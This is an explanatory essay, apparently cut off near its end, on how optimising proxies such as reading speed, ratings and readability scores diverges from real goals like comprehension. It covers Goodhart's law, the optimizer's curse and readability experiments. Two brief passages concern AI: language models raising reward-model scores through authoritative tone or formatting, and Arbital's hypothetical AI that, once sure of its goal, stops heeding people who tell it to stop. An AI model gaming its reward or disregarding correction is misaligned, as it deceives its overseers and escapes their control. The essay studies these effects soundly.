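# Optimising a human signal that stands in for the real goal: how speed, ratings and clicks diverge from comprehension and value

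## The target, the proxy and the search between them

Many systems optimise a measurement that people can easily supply, such as a reading time, a star rating or a click, because the outcome their makers want is slow or expensive to measure. That outcome is the *target* (G in formulas), and the measurement is the *proxy* (M). The two sometimes rise together, but the proxy can also rise while the target stays the same or gets worse. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law.

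The makers of a reading app might want people to understand more of what they read. Comprehension is then the target, but measuring it would mean writing questions for every text and persuading readers to stop and answer them. The makers instead have the software adjust line length, type size and spacing to increase a proxy, reading speed in words per minute, which it can log in every session.

To compare the two, the makers need both on one scale. In an invented example, the app's old records show that a reader at 240 words per minute typically scores 70 out of 100 on a comprehension quiz, and that each further 10 words per minute goes with one more point. The makers can then convert any speed into a predicted quiz score. They try two layouts. Readers average 250 words per minute with narrow columns, which predicts a score of 71, and 270 with wide columns, which predicts 73. The makers then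 give the quiz to enough readers to estimate the average scores precisely, and find 71 for the narrow columns and 70 for the wide ones. The *discrepancy*, M minus G, is zero for the narrow layout and 3 points for the wide one.

Suppose one of those 3 points is *noise*, because unusually fast readers happened to get the wide layout that week. Noise averages out when the makers measure the same layout repeatedly. The other 2 points are *bias* and recur in every test, perhaps because long lines mean fewer jumps back to the margin, which saves time without helping anyone follow the argument. After enough retesting, the wide layout settles at 72 predicted points against 71, so the app still picks the worse layout, and the extra data makes that choice look better supported. Bias changes the ranking only when it differs between options. A timer that starts late for every layout raises all the scores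 equally and leaves the ranking the same.

The damage from the discrepancy depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly the search favours high proxy scores. A program that generates ten thousand layouts and keeps the fastest applies far more of it than a designer who picks the better of two. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the pressure as a cutoff: only options whose proxy score reaches some threshold are kept, and a higher threshold means more pressure. Whether the search is a simple comparison or something like Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test, it uses only M to score the options.

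### What people supply, and why it is cheap

Timings take almost no effort to collect once the software is running, but comprehension, the target, is harder to measure. In *The Effects of Line Length on Reading Performance of Online News Articles*, Shaikh and Chaparro had twenty college-age students read news stories at 35, 55, 75 or 95 characters per line. They needed only a clock to find that students read the 95-character lines fastest. To measure comprehension, they used six types of question, covering the title, the main idea, the main facts, the structure, incidental details and recognition of passages.

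A rating takes the reader a second or two and doesn't have to be marked against a correct answer. But it records an impression, which can differ from performance. Dyson and Kipping (1998), in *The Effects of Line Length and Method of Movement*, found that people read 100-character lines on screen faster than 25-character ones, yet judged the 100-character lines the least easy to read and 55-character lines the easiest. A designer relying on ratings would therefore have chosen 55-character lines, while one choosing between 25 and 100 characters by reading speed would have chosen 100.

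Pairwise choices require even less of people, who see two versions and pick one without having to agree on what seven out of ten means. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely heavily on such choices. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. Developers therefore collect choices between pairs of responses and train a *reward model* to predict which response people would prefer. They then tune the language model to score well on that prediction. The reward model can judge further responses at almost no cost, but it only approximates people's choices, which are themselves an approximation of their true preferences. It reduces many context-dependent values to a single number, which an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise if human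 judges tended to approve of them.

Clicks are the easiest signal to collect, since the server logs them anyway and the reader does no extra work. A reader clicks on an article before reading it, so the click can reflect what the headline promised but not whether the reader understood or valued the text.

### Goodhart's law in two wordings

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, and the bank published the paper in 1976. Goodhart's law, in its original wording, holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend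 to collapse once pressure is placed" on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online repost of his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalls it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version that most people quote came two decades later from other fields. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more universities expect them to get one. ("Target" in these quotations means the number people aim at, which is called the proxy above.) The social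 scientist Donald Campbell had arguably reached a similar law first, about how social indicators become corrupted when officials use them for decisions.

Goodhart's sentence describes a tendency in a statistical relationship. The popular version has become a rule without exceptions, which is too strong. Some proxies still track their targets after a good deal of optimisation, and those that fail do so for different reasons.

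### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four variants. In the reading app they look like this:

- In the *regressional* variant, choosing the option with the highest proxy score also favours options whose discrepancy is large. The app's fastest layout probably owes part of its lead to a lucky sample of quick readers, so comprehension improves less than the speed figure predicts.
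- In the *extremal* variant, the search reaches scores far outside the range in which anyone observed the link between proxy and target. Speed may go with understanding between 200 and 300 words per minute, and the app may still arrive at a layout that produces 600 because people only skim it.
- In the *causal* variant, somebody intervenes to raise the proxy by a route that does not improve the target. The app starts to scroll the text automatically at a brisk pace, which raises words per minute and leaves readers understanding no more than before.
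- In the *adversarial* variant, other people with aims of their own learn what the proxy is and act on it. If the app gives out badges for speed, some readers will flick through pages unread.

The regressional and extremal effects require only selection among existing options, whereas the causal effect requires an intervention and the adversarial effect requires a second party. The effects often occur together, and can do so in a single layout, but distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies. For example, repeating the measurement will expose a lucky sample of readers but won't correct for automatic scrolling, which will raise the measured speed again.

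*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier essay on the four variants, disputes that the first variant is a case of Goodhart's law. It takes up the essay's example of picking basketball players by height. Height predicts ability imperfectly, so the tallest candidate will seldom be the best player. But if taller candidates are better on average all the way up, height is no worse a guide at the top than in the middle. The reply's reading of the law's two wordings seems right, since the relationship hasn't collapsed and height is still a good measure. Under purely regressional error, the highest-scoring layout is still the best bet. The effect matters because, as Manheim and Garrabrant show, it affects every inexact measure, and makers who forget it will expect more from the winning layout than they get.

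### Three outcomes that look alike from the proxy's side

Suppose the app adopts a new layout and reading speed rises by 30 words per minute, which, based on the old records, should mean 3 more quiz points. Comprehension might actually rise by 1 point, stay the same or drop by 3. People use "Goodhart's law" for all three cases, and a dashboard that shows only speed looks the same in each, but the app's makers should respond differently. If comprehension rose by 1 point, the layout still helped. If it stayed the same, the effort was wasted, and if it dropped, every further step does harm. The last case, in which the proxy still rises while the target falls, is called *overoptimisation*.

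Reading research has examples of more than one of these outcomes. In Dyson and Kipping's experiments, reading speed rose with longer lines while comprehension stayed constant, which is the flat outcome. But Dyson later reported in *Line length revisited* that the speed advantage did not reappear consistently when the original study was changed, and that other screen studies had mixed results, although none found long lines slower. A constant quiz score can also mean that the quiz was not sensitive enough to detect a small change.

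Comprehension can fall when people read faster. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) put readers of English under increasing time pressure. The readers sped up by skipping more words and looking back less often, and their multiple-choice accuracy and free recall both declined. This fits the trade-off between speed and accuracy described in *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of the science behind speed-reading courses and apps. The experiment changed the time limit but not the layout, so it leaves open whether wider columns would also make readers go faster and understand less.

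Faster reading does not always reduce understanding. *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels* describes an experiment by Walczyk and colleagues in which mild time pressure improved comprehension, apparently because readers tried harder. The same article cites older work by Poulton, in which readers retained significantly more when their speed fell from about 300 words per minute to about 150. Comprehension can rise or fall as speed increases, depending on what made people read faster.

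Theorists have named the possible outcomes but define them slightly differently. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law *weak* when pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) base their definitions on what happens as the cutoff on the proxy rises without limit. Under their strong law, the expected target falls to its minimum. Under their weak law, it stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, so the label also covers a target that improves for a while and then stalls. They add a *benign* law, under which the correlation between proxy and target falls to zero among the top-scoring options, yet the target still rises to its maximum. Which law holds depends largely on how often extreme discrepancies between proxy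 and target occur compared with extreme values of the target.

When speed no longer predicts comprehension among the fastest layouts, it may still be a useful proxy overall. In the benign case, it has only become uninformative about small differences at the top, and the fast layouts as a group are still better understood than the slow ones.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

The opposite mistake is more common. The makers of the reading app had a reason to trust speed, since in their records faster readers understood more. Suppose one reader reads 200 words per minute and scores 66 on comprehension, while another reads 300 and scores 76. The second is more skilled, and skill produces both the speed and the score. A new layout then makes each of them 30 words per minute faster but lowers each score by 3 points. The first now reads 230 words per minute and scores 63, and the second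 reads 330 and scores 73. The faster reader still scores 10 points higher, so the correlation across readers is as strong as before, even though both readers now understand less.

The makers needed to know how one person's comprehension changes when a change of layout alters that person's reading speed. The records covered readers using a single layout, so they could only show how speed and comprehension vary between people. Even that correlation is less reliable than it looks. *Individual Differences in Cue Weighting in Sentence Comprehension* starts from the assumption that faster readers analyse sentences more thoroughly, then lists findings that contradict it. In one study, faster native speakers understood some misleadingly built sentences less accurately than slower ones. Readers may speed up because they are skimming, because they fail to retrieve something from memory, or because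 they leave part of a sentence's meaning vague.

Past data also cover only the layouts that someone has already tried, and a search is designed to move away from those. Central banks had a similar problem in the 1970s. They carefully chose the measures of money with the steadiest record, but that record came from years when nobody was using those measures to guide policy.

The makers therefore need high *proxy validity*, which is the degree to which changes made to raise the proxy also raise the target. For line length, they can measure it only by changing the lines and giving readers the quiz.

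## Why the best measured score is too good

People who take a proxy's highest score at face value will be misled even if the proxy is perfectly valid. Suppose the makers of the reading app have given enough quizzes to know that any layout that truly speeds readers up by 10 words per minute also raises comprehension by one point. The only remaining error is random variation in which readers end up in each test. The makers test twenty layouts once each and adopt the one with the highest measured speed. On average, that measurement will be higher than the layout's real speed, even though each of the twenty measurements was as likely to be too low as too high.

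*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The name echoes the *winner's curse* of auctions, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay. The two terms are now largely interchangeable.

### Why unbiased scores still disappoint

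The proof is short. Call the option with the highest measured score the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. They may or may not be the same option. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, links two inequalities:

M(winner) − G(winner) ≥ M(winner) − G(best) ≥ M(best) − G(best)

The first holds because no option is truly better than the best, and the second because no option scored higher than the winner. The measurements don't affect which option is truly best, so the noise in that option's score averages to zero, and so does the right-hand side. The left-hand side is how far the winner falls short of its score, so its average cannot be below zero. It is above zero if noise sometimes makes another option outscore the best one.

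In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its score by 0.85 on average. This gap is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise in a speed test has a standard deviation of 20 words per minute, then among three identical layouts, the one with the fastest measured speed will look about 17 words per minute faster than it is, on average.

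The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. The chance that all *n* draws fall below a given level is the chance that a single draw does, raised to the power *n*, so a high maximum becomes more likely as *n* rises. The average maximum is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

Disappointment is greatest when the options are identical, because real differences help the best option win. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation of noise apart, the best one wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 for this case. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to a simulation error and noted that disappointment falls more slowly with separation than they had first reported. It falls to 0.07 when the separation is three standard deviations.

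Errors inflate the winner's score less, on average, when all the options share them. Take two equally good options whose scores come out either too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high on average. If the errors always match, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's score is right on average. The app's makers can use this by testing every layout on the same readers, since an unusually quick group then raises all the scores together.

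### How much of the lead is real

To estimate how much of a winner's lead is luck, the makers need a *prior*, a description of how much layouts truly differ before anyone tests them. Suppose true speeds follow a normal distribution around the average layout with variance τ², and each test adds independent normal noise with variance σ². Measured speeds then have variance τ² + σ². The best prediction of a layout's true speed from its measured speed is a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measured speed. Because the noise is independent of the true speed, the covariance is just τ², and the slope is

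k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If a layout's measured speed is *x* words per minute above average, we should therefore expect its true speed to be only *k* times *x* above average. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* and *k* the shrinkage factor.

Suppose the true speeds of the twenty layouts have a standard deviation of 5 words per minute and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The shrinkage factor is 25 / (25 + 400), or 1/17. Measured speeds have a standard deviation of √425, about 20.6, and the highest of twenty is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner appears to be 1.87 × 20.6 = 38.5 words per minute faster than the average layout, but its true lead is a seventeenth of that, about 2.3. The makers expect a gain of nearly 4 quiz points and get about 0.2. The truly fastest layout would have been about 9 words per minute faster than the average.

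The same calculation for other numbers of layouts gives:

| Layouts tested | Winner's measured lead (words per minute) | Winner's true lead (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 31.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 38.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 51.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 66.8 | 3.9 |

Testing 1,000 layouts instead of 20 adds 28 words per minute to the winner's reported lead but less than 2 to its real lead. Under these assumptions, noise slows optimisation and inflates its reported gains, but it does not make the target fall. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) likewise places the problem in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. Larger tests reduce both effects. With sixteen times as many readers per layout, the noise falls to 5 words per minute, and the best of 20 layouts has a measured lead of 13 words per minute and a real lead of between 6 and 7.

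All this assumes that every option has the same amount of noise. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives an example where the noise differs. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, yet the highest belongs to a losing action about nine times in ten, so choosing it loses about $17 on average. A random pick would lose only $5 on average. With just one action of each kind, choosing the higher estimate would lose about $1.50 on average, so in this example noise alone makes a wider search lower the target. The app's makers could run into this if they tried their strangest layouts on a handful of readers and those layouts were also the worst.

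### Measuring again, or shrinking the score

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new readers. The noise in the second test is independent of the noise that put the layout first, so the second result is right on average, provided that the new readers and conditions resemble the old ones. The makers should report that result alone, because averaging it with the first would bring back half the overestimate. But a reliable retest can require many readers. The winner of twenty is truly about 2 words per minute ahead, and a single test has noise of 20, so the winner could easily come out behind in one retest. Cutting the noise to 1 word per minute would take 400 times as many readers as the original test had. If the makers retest the top five and choose again by the new scores, the new winner will also look too good.

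Shrinkage corrects the scores without needing new readers. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior and then choosing by the corrected estimates. Choosing the highest corrected estimate does not make it too high on average, because each estimate is already right on average given the observed scores, and the choice depends only on those scores. Raw scores lack this protection because they are right on average for a given true value, which nobody knows when choosing.

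If all the layouts have the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage reduces every lead by the same factor, so the same layout still wins. When the noise differs, shrinkage can change which layout wins. Suppose one layout measures 38 words per minute above average with noise of 20, and another measures 10 above average with noise of 2, after a test a hundred times as large. With the prior from the example, the first lead shrinks to about 2 and the second to about 9, so the makers should choose the second layout.

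The weak point is the prior. In the comments under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends the Bayesian remedy, several readers ask where it is supposed to come from. One source is the data. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes how geneticists, who look for the strongest among a great many genetic associations, use Tweedie's formula. For a score *z* with noise of standard deviation 1, it gives the corrected estimate as

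z + d/dz log p(z)

where *p(z)* is the distribution of all the observed scores. The formula needs no separate knowledge of the prior, because the spread of the scores already reflects it. But that works only with enough scores to estimate the spread well. In the app, true differences contribute 25 to a total variance of 425, and a variance estimated from twenty layouts is typically off by well over 100. The makers would have to get their prior from earlier experiments or from judgement.

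Ben-Haim's notes describe a method that doesn't use priors. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result and prefers the option that would still reach it after the largest error, measured in units of that option's own noise. If the makers need at least 5 words per minute, the layout measured at 10 with noise of 2 can tolerate an error of 2.5 units, while the one measured at 38 with noise of 20 can tolerate only 1.65. If they need 8, the order reverses, so the choice depends on a judgement about the requirement instead of one about the prior.

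### Gains of 60% where none were possible

The winner's curse is harder to notice when a system picks an option for each person. Suppose the app tests two equally good layouts on every reader and keeps the faster one for each. With noise of 20 words per minute per test, each reader's chosen layout looks about 11 words per minute better than it is, and averaging over a million readers doesn't remove that error. Studies that choose a font for each reader can have the same bias.

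Analysts often can't try every option on every person, so they train a model to predict the missing outcomes. They give each person the option with the best predicted outcome, then add up the predictions to estimate the benefit. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that optimised a decision with an estimated model and reported an improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 evaluated the new decisions with a model, and 35 of those used the same model to make and evaluate the decisions.

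To see how far this can mislead, they simulated assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work, a problem that researchers have tackled with such models. They generated refugees with the mix of ages, education levels and countries of origin in published US data, and placed them at random in 43 locations. Half of each refugee's chance of employment depended on the refugee and half on the location, and no location suited some refugees better than others. Because every location was filled to capacity, reassigning people could not change the expected employment rate. The researchers then trained prediction models on 33,000 refugees and used the same models both to find the best assignment for 1,000 new refugees and to estimate how much it would raise employment. They evaluated 250 such assignments for each type of model.

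The true effect in the simulation was zero, but gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the best-known refugee study, predicted gains of around 60%. Two other types of model gave estimates that were moderately too high, though they did worse than the trees in other versions of the simulation. Published estimates for refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that this way of evaluating gains can produce large estimates whether or not any gains exist, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false.

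A common defence is to split the data and train one model on each part, using the first to choose the assignments and the second to evaluate them. This removes the part of the curse that comes from noise, because the two models' random errors are unrelated. But two models of the same type can share a bias, and Bastani and colleagues prove that splitting then fails. In their simplest example, the outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment and collapses to zero just before the maximum. Suppose it rises to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the full dose. A straight line through the origin fits this data with a typical error of only about 6, but it predicts 99.5 for the full dose. An optimiser will choose the full dose, and any number of fresh datasets will produce the same line. Ordinary A/B tests, which compare the average results of a few options, avoid this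 failure because an average is unbiased for the quantity it measures.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who first proposed refugee matching, replied with real outcomes in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They checked the model's predicted gains against the records of a US resettlement agency whose past placements were close to random. One check counts only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The others start from the model's predictions and correct them with actual outcomes. On the original data, where 33.7% of refugees found work, the model had predicted a gain of about 13 percentage points, and the checks gave gains of 10 to 21 points. On newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points for one version of the assignment, and the checks gave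 4.3, 8.5 and 8.6.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their results. They suggest that their models may have understated the benefit of good matches, because the models pull extreme predictions towards the average. The checks are good evidence that some of the gain is real, but they leave its size uncertain. Several of the confidence intervals include zero, and one runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 23.6.

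### Goodhart's Curse

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for the combination of the winner's curse and a wrongly specified goal. Arbital describes it as the tendency of a powerful optimiser to find places where the proxy exceeds the target, whether or not anyone intended this. It happens because high proxy scores are more common where the proxy overstates the target.

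Suppose the makers now measure each of the twenty layouts so thoroughly that no noise remains, but speed overstates or understates each layout's benefit by an amount fixed for that layout. These biases have a standard deviation of 20 words per minute across layouts, as the noise did before. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the winner again appears 38.5 ahead and is worth only 2.3. But a retest on new readers now gives 38.5 again. Shrinkage would still give the right answer if the makers knew how much the biases varied, but they can't learn that from speed measurements alone.

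Arbital separates these errors with three letters. *V* is what people really want, *T* is the goal they formally gave the system, and *U* is the system's current estimate of *T*. In the app, *V* is comprehension, *T* is a layout's true average speed and *U* is its measured speed. More data brings *U* closer to *T* but does not narrow the gap between *T* and *V*. A more capable optimiser searches more options, so it has more chances to find one where that gap is large.

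Some researchers propose making an AI system uncertain about its goal so that it avoids actions that might turn out badly. Arbital objects that the system is uncertain about *T*, while the danger comes from the difference between *T* and *V*. In its example, an AI's formal goal depends on what human brains want. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a human warning as useful evidence and holds back. After studying brains in detail, it becomes certain about *T*, concludes that brains want heroin most, and no longer has a reason to heed people who tell it to stop. The same argument applies to the Bayesian remedy for the winner's curse, since a wide enough search will find options for which the prior or the noise estimate is wrong.

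This argument concerns what a search tends to find, and it doesn't establish that the target must fall. According to Arbital, the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse are still missing, and Scott Garrabrant has given a counterexample. If proxy and target are jointly normal and positively correlated, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. The twenty layouts fit that description with either noise or bias, which is why the winner was still 2.3 words per minute better than average. This result depends on the normal distribution, and it can fail when the discrepancies are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common.

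## Signals that predict comprehension without causing it

In the reading app's records, faster readers understood more, but a layout that made everyone read faster could still reduce their comprehension. Readability formulas raise the same problem. They estimate how hard a text is from countable features, usually the length or familiarity of its words and the length of its sentences. The score is a proxy for comprehension. Anyone can rewrite a text to improve its score and then check whether readers understand it better, so the causal variant of Goodhart's law is unusually easy to test with these formulas.

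### What the formulas count

A readability formula is a regression equation, as Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does One Size Fit All?* Its makers typically test how well people understand a collection of existing texts, count some features of each text, and find the weights that best predict the test results. Rudolf Flesch published one of the best-known formulas, Flesch Reading Ease, in 1948. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of how well language models explain things, uses it in this form:

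206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. An invented sentence from a maintenance manual, "The pump stopped because the operator had closed the intake valve," has 11 words and 16 syllables, so it scores 206.8 − 11.2 − 123.1, or about 72.6. Replacing "because" with a full stop leaves two sentences with a total of 10 words and 14 syllables, which score 206.8 − 5.1 − 118.4, or about 83.3. The score has improved by nearly 11 points, but readers now have to work out that closing the valve stopped the pump. Mesmer and colleagues cite experiments in which cutting connecting words such as "but" and "while" left readers with more to infer. Word order doesn't affect the score, so the nonsensical "The intake valve stopped. The pump had closed the operator" also gets 83.3.

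Readability formulas predict comprehension well on texts that already exist. *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes a 1928 formula that Vogel and Washburne based on 700 books children had said they liked. Its predictions correlated 0.85 with the average reading-test scores of the children who had read each book. Some of that accuracy comes from averaging over many readers and from including both very easy and very hard books. In a 1966 study by Bormuth, text features accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation in comprehension. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated the study in 1975 with seventh-graders and texts suited to them, the figure fell to between 20 and 40%. Anderson and Davison guess that the best formulas would explain about 10% of the variation for individual readers.

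All these figures describe texts that were not written to meet a formula score. By the end of the 1970s, officials were also using the formulas to control new writing. Two thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents used a formula score as the criterion, and the armed forces were putting scores into their specifications for manuals. The Navy alone added or revised 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year, far too many to test on sailors.

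### The Navy experiments

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested for the Navy whether this use of the formulas made sense. They took eight passages from a standard reading test, four narrative and four expository, and wrote three new versions of each. In the first, they replaced words missing from lists of common words, which changed 26% of the content words. In the second, they rewrote the text in simple sentences of no more than two phrases, which cut the average sentence from 21.3 words to 9.8. The third combined both changes.

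A military version of Flesch's formula, which gives its result as a US school grade, rated the original passages at grade 11.3. Simpler vocabulary lowered that to 9.6, simpler sentences to 7.7, and both together to 5.5. (A table in the same report gives 11.5, 10.1, 7.3 and 5.5 for these four versions.) By this formula, the passages with both changes should have suited readers almost six school years younger.

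Duffy and U'Ren tested 1,169 male recruits, most of them aged 17 to 20, in four experiments, and reanalysed some of the results in a fifth. Each recruit took a separate test of reading ability, then read only one version of the passages. In the table, the scores for original and simple vocabulary each include passages with original sentences and passages with simplified ones.

| Experiment | Recruits | Task | Scores |
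|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Multiple-choice questions before and after each passage, with time to read at 100 words per minute | Original vocabulary 60.0%, simple vocabulary 63.3%; no significant effect of simpler sentences |
| 2 | 571 | The standard timed test, with questions beside the passage and just over half the time | Low-ability readers: original vocabulary 26.0%, simple vocabulary 30.7%; no significant effect of simpler sentences |
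| 3 | 124 | Filling in every fifth word of two passages, with no time limit | 1.5 points higher with both changes than with neither; no significant effects |
| 4 | 244 | As in experiment 1, but with questions only after reading | Low-ability readers: 13% better with simple vocabulary; high-ability readers: almost no change |

In experiment 1, the recruits knew what they were looking for, like a mechanic looking up one fact in a manual. Experiment 2 put them under time pressure, and only 11% answered the last question. Experiment 3 dropped the multiple-choice questions because people can often answer them without reading the passage. The randomly assigned groups differed in ability in experiments 2 and 3, so Duffy and U'Ren excluded the high-ability readers from the main analysis of experiment 2 and adjusted the scores in experiment 3.

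Experiment 4 required recruits to remember what they had read, and it produced the only gain that Duffy and U'Ren considered large enough to matter in practice. The readability score predicted that gain poorly. Changing only the vocabulary improved the score least, by less than two grades, but helped low-ability readers most. These readers did less well on the passages with both changes, which scored about four grades easier still.

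Experiment 5 tested whether the questions were sensitive enough to register differences in difficulty, by comparing the eight passages with one another using the data from experiments 1 and 4. Among the original passages, the correlation between grade level and correct answers was −0.70 in experiment 1 and −0.57 in experiment 4, so recruits did worse on passages that the formula rated as harder. With both changes made, the correlations were −0.77 and −0.84. They were close to zero only for the passages with simplified vocabulary alone. Eight passages are too few to give precise figures, but the questions could clearly detect differences in difficulty. The formula predicted which passages the recruits would find harder, yet rewriting a passage to lower its score by almost six grades barely changed how well they understood it.

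### A common cause

Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a good writer may simply be a conscientious one, who uses plain words and short sentences but also organises the material well, gives examples and makes the transitions clear. As a causal diagram, the idea looks like this:

```
                  ┌──> short words and sentences ──> better readability score
careful writer ───┤
                  └──> good organisation, examples ──> better comprehension
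```

When we compare texts by different writers, shorter sentences tend to go with better organisation, so the score predicts comprehension. If an editor only shortens the sentences of a finished text, the score improves but the organisation and comprehension stay the same.

The experiments fit this diagram but don't prove it, because Duffy and U'Ren never varied the organisation of a passage. The subject of a text could be another common cause. A text about kidney disease needs long technical words and is hard to follow for reasons that have little to do with its sentences. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles in original and simplified versions. They compared measures of reading ease, such as how long readers' eyes rested on each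 word, with the ratings of 20 scoring methods, including traditional formulas, commercial systems and language models. Most methods, and the traditional formulas in particular, predicted differences in ease between unrelated texts better than the change in ease between two versions of one text. The study didn't measure comprehension, but we would expect this result if the formulas' scores partly reflect the subject of a text.

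The diagram should also have a direct arrow from familiar words to comprehension, at least for weak readers who must remember what they read. Mesmer and colleagues report that in studies that altered texts, changes to vocabulary affected comprehension more than changes to sentence structure. But Flesch's formula measures word length, which is only loosely related to familiarity. Anderson and Davison cite an estimate that printed school English contains about 240,000 different words, of which 139,000 are compounds or derivatives that readers can work out from their parts, such as "rustproof" and "helplessness". "Tort" is much harder, though it has only one syllable. An editor who swaps long words for short ones will raise the score whether or not the short words are more familiar.

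### The case for simpler text

George Klare, a leading readability researcher, knew that simplification often failed in experiments. His 1963 review found only six controlled studies, and just one showed a benefit, from simpler vocabulary. In 1976 he argued that most such failures could be explained. Readers who are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time can cope with a difficult text, so an easier version won't help them. He also thought that a revision had to change both words and sentences enough to take the text from above the readers' level to below it. He warned writers not to "write to the formula" by mechanically shortening words and sentences.

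Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments around these conditions. The recruits didn't know the topics and had little reason to try hard, and in experiment 2 they were short of time. The revisions in that experiment took the passages from about three grades above the low-ability readers' level to about two grades below it. If Klare was right, simplifying both words and sentences should have helped these readers most, but the gain was small.

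A stronger objection is that the revisions may have been poor. One passage describes Spanish soldiers creeping through a city at night after a battle. In the original, a single sentence explains that heaps of dead showed where the fighting had been worst. The simplified version splits this into several short sentences and leaves readers to work out how the bodies relate to the fighting. A good editor might have kept that connection. The experiments are therefore good evidence against simplifying by rule and checking the result with a formula, but weaker evidence against simplifying with judgement.

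Later studies have been more favourable to simplification. In *Simplification of literary and scientific texts to improve reading fluency and comprehension* (Javourey-Drevet, Dufau and colleagues, 2022), French-speaking second graders read simplified texts faster and understood them better, and poor readers benefited most. *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension* (Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies in which simplification helped children with dyslexia, adults with very low literacy and, in most cases, people reading in a second language.

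The 180 readers in their own experiment needed less help, since all were adult native speakers of English and three quarters were university students. They read news articles that experienced staff at a language-teaching website had simplified using their judgement rather than a formula. Correct answers rose from 80.0% on the original paragraphs to 82.4% on the simplified ones. The gains were largest among people who did badly on the originals, but luck probably explains part of that. Each person answered only 27 questions on each version, and someone who was unlucky on the originals would tend to do better on the simplified paragraphs even if simplification had no effect.

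### Text simplified by language models

Language models can quickly rewrite text in plainer words, but researchers still often judge the result with a formula. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) surveyed language-processing research on plain-language summaries from 2013 to 2025 and found that the most popular readability measure was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which uses the same counts as Flesch Reading Ease. Some recent studies have also tested whether readers understand the rewritten text.

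The largest of these, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), comes from Google and used Gemini models to simplify 31 passages on subjects from law to biomedicine. The researchers first improved the simplifying model's instructions over 824 automated rounds. This search also optimised a proxy, a score in which one Gemini model rated how readable each rewrite was and another subtracted points for lost, added or distorted information. They didn't use a traditional formula because changes in the Flesch-Kincaid score had matched human judgements of ease only weakly.

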